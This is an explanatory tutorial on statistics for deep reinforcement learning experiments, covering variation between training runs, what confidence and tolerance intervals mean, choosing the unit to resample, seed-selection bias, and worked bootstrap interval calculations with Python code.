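# Bootstrap confidence intervals for deep reinforcement learning results, and when wide intervals call for more training runs

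## Why training runs differ and what a confidence interval measures

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. The agent's experience is usually divided into episodes, each a single attempt at the task, and its return is the total reward it collects in one episode. Researchers rank algorithms by the returns their agents reach. But two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different returns, so an average over a few runs is uncertain. A confidence interval puts a range around that average, and the bootstrap is a general way of computing the range from the existing results.

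In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The algorithm was TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which improves the agent in small, bounded steps. The ten runs (complete, independent trainings) differed only in the seed, the number that starts a run's random number generators. The researchers then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (return plotted against training time) within each group. The two averages looked like they came from different algorithms. A two-sample t-test, the standard test for a difference between two group means, gave t = -9.09 and p = 0.0016 when averaged over the whole of training.

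That p-value needs to be read with care, because returns at neighbouring points of a learning curve are closely related. Even with a valid test at the 5 percent level, about one such split in twenty will show a significant difference. The experiment therefore shows that groups of five can be badly misleading, but not how often they are. Henderson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second algorithm and a second task and reached the same conclusion.

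### How many runs papers report

Five runs was normal at the time. Henderson and colleagues tabulated the number of runs, which they call "trials", in seven well-known papers. The papers that introduced TRPO and DDPG, another algorithm for simulated robots, each used five. The paper on PPO, a successor to TRPO, used between three and nine. The A3C paper reported only its top five runs, and the ACKTR paper only its top two or three, which is a worse problem than having few runs. An average over the best runs of a larger batch is a poor guide to how the algorithm usually performs, and no interval computed from those runs can correct for that selection.

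*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) charts the number of training runs in representative papers by year of publication. Using five or fewer runs became common with DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games. Computing time explains much of this, since five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time under the standard protocol. But run counts were also low on Atari 100k, a benchmark that requires less computation and gives the agent only two or three hours of play per game. Most published results on it came from three or five runs, and a few from ten or twenty.

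Papers from 2026 differ in how many training runs they use per result. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable older ones, and they used ten runs per result unless they stated otherwise. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to language-model agents, used a single run with seed 0 for each of its original main results and two runs for some additional experiments.

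### Where the differences come from

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the causes of differences between runs into nature and nurture. Nature is the neural network's random initial weights. Nurture is the data the agent encounters during training, which varies because the environment may behave randomly and the agent takes some random actions to explore. The two interact because an agent generates its own training data. An agent that happens to find the goal early will learn from better experience for the rest of the run than one that does not.

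Hardware can also make runs differ. Graphics processors may add up the same numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow over millions of updates. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn that fixing the seed may not remove all the randomness. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compares five pairs of repeated runs on one task and finds returns that differ by as much as 47 percent at the same stage of training. On MetaDrive, a driving simulator, repeating a run changed the outcome about as much as changing its seed. The paper recommends trying to reproduce the mean over seeds and its interval rather than any individual run.

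Patterson and colleagues distinguish between an agent and an algorithm. An agent is an individual, like one rat in a maze. An algorithm with fixed settings is more like a subspecies of rat, because it produces agents that resemble each other but still differ. A paper's claim that "algorithm A does well on this task" is about the whole subspecies, but the evidence comes from only a few rats.

### A score is a draw from a distribution

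To analyze training runs statistically, an experimenter first reduces each one to a score, a single number such as the mean return over the last 100 episodes. Each score is a random draw from an unknown distribution that depends on the algorithm and the task. The observed scores are a small sample from this distribution, and its "true mean" is the average score that an unlimited number of runs would give.

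Scores from different training runs may not follow a bell curve. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, a toy task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The mean score, about -425, is a real property of the algorithm, but it describes the individual agents poorly because the most common score was about -450 and a minority reached about -250.

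Small samples can easily mislead when outcomes have two peaks like this. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), in which a language model evolves new reinforcement learning algorithms, also used a version of Mountain Car. Each run either solved the task, scoring about -130, or failed and scored exactly -200. One evolved program averaged -178.6 over three runs because two of them happened to fail. Over ten runs, it succeeded eight times and averaged -144.9.

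### Four measures that look alike on a plot

Those ten runs can illustrate what the common error bars mean. Suppose, rounding a little, that eight scored -131 and two scored -200. The mean is -144.8.

The standard deviation, s, measures the spread of scores between runs. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, with n - 1 as the divisor instead of n, and here it is about 29. The standard error, s/√n, measures the uncertainty of the mean and is about 9 with ten runs.

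A 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. The textbook interval extends t standard errors on either side of the mean, where t is a multiplier that depends on the number of runs. Patterson and colleagues give values of 4.303 for three runs, 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for a thousand. The multiplier is larger for small samples because their estimates of the standard deviation are less reliable.

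A tolerance interval instead estimates the range that contains a given share of individual runs, say 90 percent. It also has a confidence level, because the experimenter has to estimate that range from a sample. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, this takes many runs. The range from the worst observed score to the best is a 90 percent tolerance interval at 95 percent confidence only if there are at least 46 runs.

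The table shows what would happen to each measure if the program went on failing in one run out of five.

| Measure | What it describes | 10 runs | 50 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | spread between runs | 29.1 | 27.9 | 27.6 |
| Standard error | uncertainty of the mean | 9.2 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval (textbook formula) | plausible range for the true mean | -165.6 to -124.0 | -152.7 to -136.9 | -146.5 to -143.1 |
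| Tolerance interval for 90 percent of runs | range of individual scores | too few runs | -200 to -131 | -200 to -131 |

The standard error and the width of the confidence interval shrink towards zero as runs accumulate. The standard deviation and the tolerance interval settle at fixed values, because more runs don't make the algorithm more consistent. Someone choosing between two algorithms on average performance needs the confidence interval, but someone who will train one agent and use it should look at the tolerance interval, which still includes -200 after a thousand runs.

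All four can appear as the same shaded band on a plot, and people mix them up. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (2025) lists swapping the standard deviation for the standard error among the most common data entry errors in systematic reviews. Under the conference checklist attached to *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), authors should state which of the two their error bars show. The difference matters because a band of one standard error either side of the mean looks like a confidence interval, but with roughly bell-shaped scores, such bands contain the true mean only about two-thirds of the time.

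The table also shows a weakness in the textbook formula. With ten runs, the upper end of its interval is -124, which is better than any of the runs, although a mean cannot exceed the best score being averaged. The formula assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution and produces a symmetric interval, but these scores are lopsided. The same checklist includes a warning about symmetric error bars that extend outside the possible range.

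### What the 95 percent refers to

The "95 percent" describes the procedure that produced the interval. If we repeated the whole experiment many times, with ten fresh runs each time, and computed a new interval from each set, the intervals would vary but the true mean would stay the same. Coverage is the fraction of those intervals that contain the true mean. The coverage a procedure is meant to have, here 95 percent, is called its nominal coverage. Actual coverage can be lower if the procedure's assumptions fail or the sample is too small.

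Before the runs, the procedure has a 95 percent chance of producing an interval that contains the true mean. Afterwards the interval is fixed, and the true mean either lies inside it or doesn't. Many readers instead think the particular interval printed in the paper has a 95 percent chance of containing the true mean. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and attributes it to confusing what holds before seeing the data with what holds after.

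The TRPO experiment shows why this matters. If someone computed a 95 percent interval from each group of five runs, the two intervals might not overlap. Both groups came from the same algorithm, so there is only one true mean, and at least one interval must have missed it. A reader could not tell which from the reported results. Nor could the reader consistently give each interval a 95 percent chance of containing the true mean, because at most one of them can contain it.

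Giving the probability that one particular interval contains the true value requires an extra assumption. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, the analyst must specify in advance which values are plausible, in a prior distribution, and the result is then a Bayesian credible interval. The misreading persists, however. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a systematic review, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

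If an experiment is repeated, the second mean will land inside the first experiment's 95% confidence interval about 83 times in 100, not 95, according to *On variation and uncertainty*. The second mean has its own error, so the gap between the two means is typically √2 times as large as the gap between one mean and the true mean. A replication that falls just outside the original interval is therefore fairly ordinary, and weak evidence that anything went wrong.

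### The bootstrap, and the other bootstrapping

Repeating a ten-run experiment thousands of times would show the uncertainty directly in the spread of the resulting means, but this is impractical. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed using the observed sample in place of the unknown distribution. A computer draws ten scores from the ten observed ones with replacement, so some may appear twice and others not at all, then takes the mean and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of these means estimates the spread that real repetitions would have shown. In Efron's simplest example, every score is 0 or 1, and the variance can be calculated without a computer. If a fraction p of the n scores are 1, the variance of the resampled means is p(1 - p)/n. For eight successes in ten runs, that gives a standard error of about 0.13 around a success rate of 0.8. The method does not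 assume a bell curve, and a resampled mean can never fall outside the range of the observed scores, so the impossible -124 would not come up. But every resample is drawn from the same ten scores, so if those are unrepresentative, the resamples are too.

Reinforcement learning already used the word "bootstrapping" for something else. In temporal-difference learning, a family of methods at the root of DQN, the agent estimates how much future reward to expect from each situation. It updates each estimate partly from its other estimates, without waiting for the episode to end. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* calls this bootstrapping. Both uses go back to the image of pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps, which Cochran gives in *Significance* magazine as the general sense of a self-starting process, but they are otherwise unrelated. Temporal-difference bootstrapping changes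 what the agent learns and happens thousands or millions of times during a run, while the statistical bootstrap is applied after all the runs have finished and doesn't affect the agents.

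## Choosing what to resample

Before computing a bootstrap interval, an experimenter has to decide what counts as one observation. A typical experiment has two levels. Each run produces a trained agent, and the experimenter then tests that agent on many episodes, so five runs might yield 500 episode returns. A claim about an algorithm concerns what would happen if someone trained it again, so the experimenter should resample runs. Testing the same agent on a hundred episodes measures that run's score more precisely but doesn't add another run's score.

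### Five runs are not 500 observations

Suppose an experimenter trains five agents and tests each on 100 episodes. The agents' true mean returns differ with a standard deviation of 1,000, and a single agent's returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 500. If the score is the average of the 100 episodes, its variance has a part from training and a part from testing:

1,000² + 500²/100 = 1,002,500

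The standard error of the mean over five runs is √(1,002,500/5), or about 448.

The variance of a single return is 1,000² + 500² = 1,250,000. Treating the 500 episodes as independent means dividing this by 500 and taking the square root, which gives a standard error of 50 and an interval about nine times too narrow. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, this "95 percent" interval would contain the true mean only about 17 percent of the time.

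| Runs | Episodes per run | Correct standard error | Standard error if all episodes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 100 | 448 | 50 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 447 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 317 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 143 | 50 |

Extra testing barely helps here, and it makes the mistaken calculation look increasingly good. Spreading the same 500 episodes over more runs does help. The bootstrap accounts for both sources of variation if the experimenter averages the episodes within each run and then resamples those averages, because each average already includes testing noise.

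Papers from 2026 resample both training runs and test episodes. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) introduced TCIRL, an algorithm that infers a hidden rule of its environment while learning to act. They trained each algorithm 50 times per task, tested every agent on 50 episodes, and computed intervals for mean returns by resampling the 50 runs 50,000 times. These intervals describe how the average would vary if someone repeated the training. For some results they pooled all 2,500 test episodes into one percentage, but they still resampled runs to get its interval. This means drawing 50 runs with replacement and keeping each run's episodes together.

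Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, resampled test episodes instead. Liu trained eight agents on CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a maximum return of 500, and combined rules extracted from them into a single policy. Over 100 test episodes, this policy beat one selected agent by 42.31 points, with an interval from 23.98 to 61.93. The interval describes how the gap between these two fixed policies would vary with new test episodes, not how it would vary with eight newly trained agents. Liu declines to estimate variation between seeds because eight seeds are too few.

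That restraint is justified because the result depended much more on which agent Liu compared the combined policy with than on which episodes came up. Four of the eight agents reached the maximum return on the same episodes, and the combined policy was 294.04 points below the best agent. The eight agents also yield only one combined policy, so observing the whole method a second time would require training eight more.

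### Language models and test questions

When researchers use reinforcement learning to train a language model, they then score it on a benchmark, where test questions take the place of test episodes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers to a fixed question from the noise in the choice of questions. Retraining the model adds a third source of noise, which an interval computed over questions does not include.

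*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes a project on teaching models to reason in Greek that measured variation between training runs only late in the work. The researchers had interpreted small differences in accuracy for weeks and built five more sets of training data before they retrained one configuration with new seeds. Its three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on the same 1,000 questions. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and larger than the ±3.4 points they attribute to the choice of questions. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, so the figures don't measure variation in reinforcement learning, but interpreting small differences without repeating the training runs is a mistake in both settings.

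Several 2026 papers repeat the reinforcement learning itself. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* compares two training methods, *PRIOR* compares two starting models, and *MLToolBench* trains agents for machine learning tasks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* covers code-writing models of two sizes. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* tests a method that optimises the pixels of an image shown to the model. *OpenThoughts-Agent* evaluates three near-identical runs, and *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* repeats one training recipe with a second seed.

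| Paper | What was repeated | Runs | Variation between runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | two methods, averaged over 14 benchmarks | 3 each | standard deviations 0.32 and 0.34 |
| *PRIOR* | one method from two starting models | 3 each | standard deviations 0.19 and 1.08 |
| *MLToolBench* | training on task outcome only | 3 | standard deviation 1.0 |
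| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | code training, smaller and larger model | 3 per setting | standard deviations about 0.7 to 1.0 (smaller), up to about 0.5 (larger) |
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | image method on a tool-use task | 3 | standard deviation 7.4 (scores from 68.4 to 83.2) |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | agent training | 3 | spread of about 1.6 and 2.0 on two groups of benchmarks |
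| *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* | one recipe | 2 | gaps of 0.14–0.19 (retained abilities), 1.6–1.9 (tool use), 2.14–2.47 (mathematics) |

Most of these figures are around one or two points, which is small next to a gain of ten points but not next to a gain of one. In the paper that trained one recipe with two seeds, two other methods differed by 0.16 points on tool use, about a tenth of the gap between the two seeds. According to the paper, comparing models question by question controls for the noise from testing but not for the variation from training.

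The low figures may understate the variation in a full training pipeline, because in several of these experiments every run started from the same trained model, and the seed changed only the order of the training tasks and the responses the model sampled. *MLToolBench* states that its three seeds measure variation only in the reinforcement learning stage. Standard deviations from three runs are also very rough. The two in *PRIOR* differ by a factor of almost six, but if the true spreads were equal and the scores normally distributed, a ratio at least that extreme would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The variation between runs can also differ by task. The image method's scores ended within three points of each other on a mathematics benchmark but almost 15 points apart on tool use.

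Testing can add more noise than training. *OpenThoughts-Agent* evaluates the same trained model twice on every benchmark, so testing noise can be separated from differences between runs. On benchmarks with only 50 to 127 tasks, scores varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points between runs, and the paper attributes most of this to testing. More tasks or repeated evaluations would help there, unlike in the worked example.

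*GCPO* (2026) combines the levels soundly. It samples 16 responses per question, reduces each training run's results to a single score, and takes the mean and standard deviation over three runs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead pools samples from three baseline runs and four debate runs before computing statistics, to increase statistical power. But samples from one run share that run's training, just as the 100 episodes did. The four debate runs also used different settings, so their spread reflects both the settings and chance.

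Sometimes there is only one trained model to test. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) evaluates published models by bootstrapping over test problems, and warns that its standard deviations do not describe training variance. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) gives a similar warning about standard deviations from four rounds of evaluation. Both approaches are legitimate ways to measure a particular model.

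*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, similarly accepts a single seed for measuring a model's speed but not for claiming a two-point gain from reinforcement learning. The rule is better than the guide's argument for it, which is that a small spread within one run can show that the variation between seeds must also be small. In the worked example, no number of episodes from one agent could reveal the standard deviation of 1,000 between agents.

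### Reducing a run to one score

Resampling runs requires one score per run, and the choice of score determines what the interval estimates. The return of the final checkpoint, the last saved version of the agent, measures the end product of training but can depend heavily on when training stopped. In the experiments by Corazza and colleagues, a typical DQN agent's return had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points across its last 20 checkpoints, depending on the task and the version of DQN. They therefore used a smoothed score, averaged over recent checkpoints. When they scored only the final checkpoint, TCIRL still beat DQN, but the DQN runs were more spread out.

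Agarwal and colleagues describe averaging the final training episodes as typical and relatively safe. Those episodes include the random actions the agent takes to explore, so their average return can be lower than in separate tests with exploration turned off. An average over all of training instead favours agents that learn quickly, and it suits tasks where the agent has to perform well while it is still learning.

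The length limit on episodes matters too. Patterson and colleagues trained an algorithm on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Short limits raised the mean and hid much of the variation, because they capped the total penalty for an agent that never reached the goal. The failed Mountain Car runs in the previous section all scored exactly -200, which is what a 200-step limit with a penalty of one point per step would produce.

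### Maximums and best runs

Taking the highest return seen during training biases the score upwards because it favours lucky evaluations. Suppose an agent's true mean return stays at 1,000 and each evaluation has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 100. The best of ten independent evaluations will average about 1,154. Noisier algorithms gain more from this, so the bias doesn't cancel when algorithms are compared. The bootstrap can't remove the bias, since every score is inflated, and adding runs only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

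The paper on CURL, an algorithm designed to learn from little data, reported the best of ten evaluations during training on Atari 100k, and CURL appeared to beat an earlier algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those published for CURL. They also ran each algorithm 100 times and compared scores at the end of training, which strongly favoured DER.

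They also examined SUNRISE, whose paper had reported the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. To imitate this with DER, they varied a dummy setting that had no effect on training, then picked the best of the equivalent batches of runs for each game. This selection was enough to explain much of SUNRISE's reported advantage.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that "train N agents and keep the best" is a different algorithm from training one agent. A researcher might report the best of N runs because a practitioner would also keep the best agent, but those runs provide only one observation of that algorithm. Estimating its average performance takes several batches of N runs.

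Averaging the best few runs has a similar effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of 30 average about 1.4 standard deviations above the true mean, or more than 1,400 points in the worked example. They also lie closer together than five unselected runs would, so the interval is too narrow as well as too high. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for SAC, an algorithm for continuous control, on HalfCheetah. The original paper used five runs. With 30 runs and an exploration phase that the paper hadn't mentioned, they matched its mean but found more variation. They came closest to the published curves by deliberately keeping the best five of 30 seeds. This shows how easily selection can produce a convincing result, though it doesn't prove that the original researchers selected seeds.

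### Shared and reused seeds

Researchers often train two algorithms with the same list of seeds. If a seed gives both algorithms the same difficult starting positions, subtracting one score from the other removes some of the effect of those positions. The pair is then the unit to resample, so the experimenter computes one difference per seed and resamples the differences. Corazza and colleagues did this with 50 seeds.

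Pairing narrows the interval only if the two scores tend to rise and fall together, and a shared seed doesn't guarantee that. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with neural networks of different sizes, where each program uses a single random number generator. Setting up the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two environments start in different states despite the shared seed. Using separate generators for the agent and the environment avoids this, but the benefit of pairing may still be small. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 100 times and then repeated the runs with the same seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. If an algorithm's scores correlate weakly with its own under the same seeds, they are unlikely to correlate much better with another algorithm's. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*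 (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) treats runs of different algorithms as unpaired.

*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* provides an example in which pairing runs by seed widens the confidence interval. The new method beat the baseline by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points on three shared seeds, which gives a paired 95 percent t-interval of 1.64 to 4.65 for the mean gain. Treating the six runs as independent would have given about 2.4 to 3.9. The baseline's best seed was the new method's worst, so the differences varied more than either method's scores. Three pairs are too few to tell whether that was chance. An experimenter should decide on pairing before seeing which interval is narrower.

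Reusing seeds from tuning is a more serious problem. Before the main experiment, researchers usually try several hyperparameter settings, such as different learning rates, and keep the best. If ten equally good settings are each tried with five runs from the worked example, the highest average will be about 690 points too high because its seeds were lucky. If the final result includes those same five runs, the interval will be centred on that inflated average.

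The usual way to avoid bias from tuning is to choose the hyperparameter setting with one group of seeds and evaluate it with new ones. As Patterson and colleagues explain, this gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, but the interval leaves out the uncertainty about whether tuning found the best one. They propose resampling the tuning runs too and choosing the best setting again in each resample, so that the final interval includes this uncertainty. The seed should never be tuned, because a seed that scores well does so by chance.

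### Bands around learning curves

The shaded band on a learning curve usually consists of many separate intervals. Corazza and colleagues, for example, computed an interval from 2,000 resamples at each of 501 checkpoints. The 95 percent confidence level applies to each checkpoint separately, so the chance that the band contains the entire true curve is lower. For 20 independent points, it would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Neighbouring checkpoints come from the same runs and are closely related, so the actual chance is higher than this calculation gives, but still below 95 percent.

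This matters when someone searches a plot for the place where two algorithms separate. If a band around their difference excludes zero at step 200,000, that is good evidence if the experimenter chose the step in advance, but weaker evidence if it was the most favourable of 501 steps. To compare learning speed, it is safer to choose beforehand a summary that gives each run one score. Corazza and colleagues averaged each run's test returns over the first 100,000 steps. On one task, TCIRL scored 15.5 points higher (interval 13.7 to 17.6) than a version that restarted its learning whenever it revised the hidden rule.

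## Computing the interval step by step

Once each run has a single score, computing a bootstrap interval takes a few lines of code. Suppose five runs score 1,200, 2,900, 3,100, 3,300 and 3,500. Four agents learned the task, one mostly failed, and the mean is 2,800. To estimate how far that mean might move with five new runs, the experimenter follows four steps:

1. Draw five scores from the five observed ones with replacement, for example 3,100, 1,200, 3,500, 3,100 and 2,900.
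2. Take their mean, here 2,760.
3. Repeat the first two steps B times, where B is usually in the thousands.
4. Sort the B means and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

With n runs, every resample contains n scores. The means of larger resamples would vary less, so the interval would be too narrow for an experiment with n runs.

Patterson and colleagues describe this procedure with B = 10,000 as an example. In Python it looks like this:

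```
import numpy as np

scores = (1200, 2900, 3100, 3300, 3500)
rng = np.random.default_rng(seed=0)
means = rng.choice(scores, size=(10000, 5)).mean(axis=1)

low, high = np.percentile(means, (2.5, 97.5))
m = np.mean(scores)
print("percentile interval:", low, high)
print("pivotal interval:", 2*m - high, 2*m - low)
```

The last line prints a second type of interval, which uses the same resampled means in a different way.

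### How one bad run sets the lower end

Drawing five times with replacement from five scores gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible ordered samples, all equally likely. A computer can list them all, so the percentile interval for this example can be calculated exactly, without random sampling. It runs from 1,960 to 3,340.

The lower end depends mainly on how often the failed run appears in a resample:

| Copies of the 1,200 | Number of resamples | Share | Range of means |
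|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 32.8% | 2,900 to 3,500 |
| 1 | 1,280 | 41.0% | 2,560 to 3,040 |
| 2 | 640 | 20.5% | 2,220 to 2,580 |
| 3 | 160 | 5.1% | 1,880 to 2,120 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.6% | 1,540 to 1,660 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.03% | 1,200 |

The lower end of the interval is the 2.5th percentile, which is the 79th lowest of the 3,125 means. The failed run's score of 1,200 appears four or five times in 21 resamples and three times in another 160. The 79th lowest mean therefore comes from a resample with three copies, and counting up through those gives 1,960. The upper end comes from resamples that don't include the failed run.

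The resample at the lower end has three copies of the worst score among its five values, so the lower end moves by three fifths of any change in that score. If the failed run had scored 700 instead of 1,200, the mean would drop by 100 and the lower end would drop by 300, to 1,660, while the upper end would stay at 3,340.

### The pivotal interval

The pivotal interval, also called the basic or reverse percentile interval, reflects the percentile interval around the observed mean. If m is the observed mean and q2.5 and q97.5 are the two percentiles of the resampled means, the formulas are:

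- percentile interval: from q2.5 to q97.5
- pivotal interval: from 2m − q97.5 to 2m − q2.5

For the five scores, the pivotal interval runs from 5,600 − 3,340 = 2,260 to 5,600 − 1,960 = 3,640.

About one resampled mean in 40 falls 840 or more below the observed mean. If the means of real experiments vary around the true mean in the same way, about one experiment in 40 will produce a mean at least 840 below the true one. The interval has to extend 840 above the observed mean to allow for this experiment being one of those. This is why the reflection turns a long lower tail in the resampled means into a long upper side of the interval.

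Both intervals are 1,380 wide. The percentile interval extends 840 below the mean and 540 above it, while the pivotal interval extends 540 below and 840 above. The pivotal interval also extends past the best observed run, 3,500. That can be reasonable, because all five runs may have been unlucky, but an interval should not extend past the maximum possible score. For the Mountain Car program with eight scores of -131 and two of -200, the percentile interval stops at -131, but the pivotal interval reaches -124, the same impossible value that the textbook formula gave.

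The percentile and pivotal intervals are the same when the resampled means are spread symmetrically around the observed mean. Henderson and colleagues published pivotal intervals from five runs per algorithm, and reflecting the ends of each interval around its mean gives the percentile interval. For ACKTR on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the mean was 2,546 and the pivotal interval was 1,875 to 3,217. Both ends are 671 from the mean, so the percentile interval would be the same. For DDPG on the same task, the mean was 1,632 and the pivotal interval was 607 to 2,370, which gives a percentile interval of about 894 to 2,657.

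This conversion requires both ends of the interval. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) summarises 30 runs per result by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. It reports bootstrap intervals in a plus-or-minus format, such as 39.22 ± 9.24, which hides any asymmetry. In the five-run example, that format would give 2,800 ± 690, or 2,110 to 3,490, which is neither the percentile nor the pivotal interval.

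### Comparison with Student's t

The textbook formula from the first section, which uses Student's t-distribution, gives a much wider interval for the same scores. Their standard deviation is about 922, so the standard error is 922/√5, or about 412. The multiplier for five runs is 2.776, which gives 2,800 ± 1,145, or about 1,655 to 3,945.

The t interval is about two thirds wider than the percentile interval, for two reasons. First, the resampled means have a standard deviation of only 369, because resampling in effect divides the squared distances from the mean by n instead of n − 1. Second, the percentile interval has no counterpart to the large t multiplier. It extends on average 690 either side of the mean, or about 1.9 of these standard deviations, which would be roughly right if the experimenter knew the true spread of the scores. Because it leaves out the uncertainty about that spread,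 the percentile interval tends to be too narrow with so few runs.

Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, and Student's t when the scores look roughly bell-shaped. Five scores are rarely enough to judge the shape. In this example, the failed run is a reason to doubt that the scores are bell-shaped, but a hundred runs might include no other failure.

### Two corrections for lopsided scores

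The studentized interval corrects a weakness in the pivotal method, which assumes that errors have the same spread whatever the observed mean. Skewed scores violate this assumption. If an experiment happens to contain no failed runs, its mean is too high and its standard deviation is small, so the overestimate looks precise.

The studentized method therefore measures each resample's error in units of that resample's own standard error:

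t* = (resampled mean − m) / (standard error computed from that resample)

The interval then has the same form as a Student's t interval, but its multipliers are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* instead of values from a printed table. It runs from m − t*97.5 × se to m − t*2.5 × se, where se is the standard error of the original scores.

For the five scores, listing every resample gives multipliers of about -1.79 and 7.76, compared with ±2.776 for Student's t. The interval runs from about -400 to 3,540. The large multiplier comes from resamples that leave out the failed run. For example, a resample with four copies of 3,300 and one of 3,500 has a mean of 3,340 and a standard error of 40, so its error of 540 is 13.5 standard errors. In five of the 3,125 resamples, all scores are identical, so the standard error is zero and t* is undefined. The interval correctly reflects how little can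 be learned from five runs about how bad the average could be, but a lower end of -400 is of little practical use. The studentized interval works better with more runs because resamples with almost no spread become rare.

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, keeps the resampled means but changes which percentiles to read. It makes two adjustments.

The bias correction, z0, measures whether the resampled means are centred on the observed mean. In the example, 46.8 percent of them fall below the observed mean of 2,800, counting each tie as half. The standard normal distribution has 46.8 percent of its area below -0.08, so z0 = -0.08.

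The acceleration, a, measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true mean changes. For a mean, it depends on the skewness of the scores:

a = Σd³ / (6 × (Σd²)^1.5)

Here d is each score's distance from the mean. The failed run makes a negative, about -0.096.

BCa then replaces the usual cut-offs of -1.96 and 1.96 on the normal curve. If z is one of those values, the new cut-off is

z0 + (z0 + z) / (1 − a(z0 + z))

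When z0 and a are both zero, the formula returns z, so BCa becomes the ordinary percentile interval. In the example, the new cut-offs are the 0.4th and 93.5th percentiles, and the interval runs from about 1,620 to 3,300. Its lower end comes from resamples with four copies of the failed run, which make up less than 1 percent of all resamples.

| Interval | Lower end | Upper end | Width | Below the mean | Above the mean |
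|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 1,960 | 3,340 | 1,380 | 840 | 540 |
| Pivotal | 2,260 | 3,640 | 1,380 | 540 | 840 |
| BCa | 1,620 | 3,300 | 1,680 | 1,180 | 500 |
| Student's t | 1,655 | 3,945 | 2,290 | 1,145 | 1,145 |
| Studentized | -400 | 3,540 | 3,940 | 3,200 | 740 |

Both corrected intervals extend further below the estimate than above it, as the percentile interval does, and only the pivotal interval extends further above. In theory, BCa and the studentized interval approach their nominal coverage faster than the simpler methods as the number of runs grows, but they must estimate skewness or spread from the same few scores. Agarwal and colleagues compared the percentile, pivotal, bias-corrected and BCa methods on Atari 100k and found BCa less effective than the percentile method when runs were few.

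### What the number of resamples does

A larger B reduces only the noise from drawing resamples at random. With B = 1,000, about 25 means lie beyond each end of a 95 percent interval, so a few unusual draws can move the ends. The exact answer for the five runs makes it possible to work out how much this matters:

| B | Means beyond each end | Typical error in the percentile, in points | Chance of finding the exact lower end, 1,960 |
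|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.49 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 250 | 0.16 | 73% |
| 50,000 | 1,250 | 0.07 | 90% |

With an error of 0.49 points, a computed 2.5th percentile may really be the 2nd or the 3rd. The effect is small in this example, because when the lower end isn't 1,960 it is usually 2,000, the next possible mean, and the difference of 40 is about 3 percent of the interval's width.

Ignoring order, the five scores can form only 126 different resamples, with 51 distinct means. With B = 50,000, even the rarest resample, five copies of the 1,200, turns up about 16 times. Raising B from 1,000 to 50,000 estimates the frequency of each resample more precisely, but adds no information about the algorithm. If the experimenter had trained only the four successful agents, every resampled mean would lie between 2,900 and 3,500, and the interval would not reflect the algorithm's occasional failures,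 however large B was.

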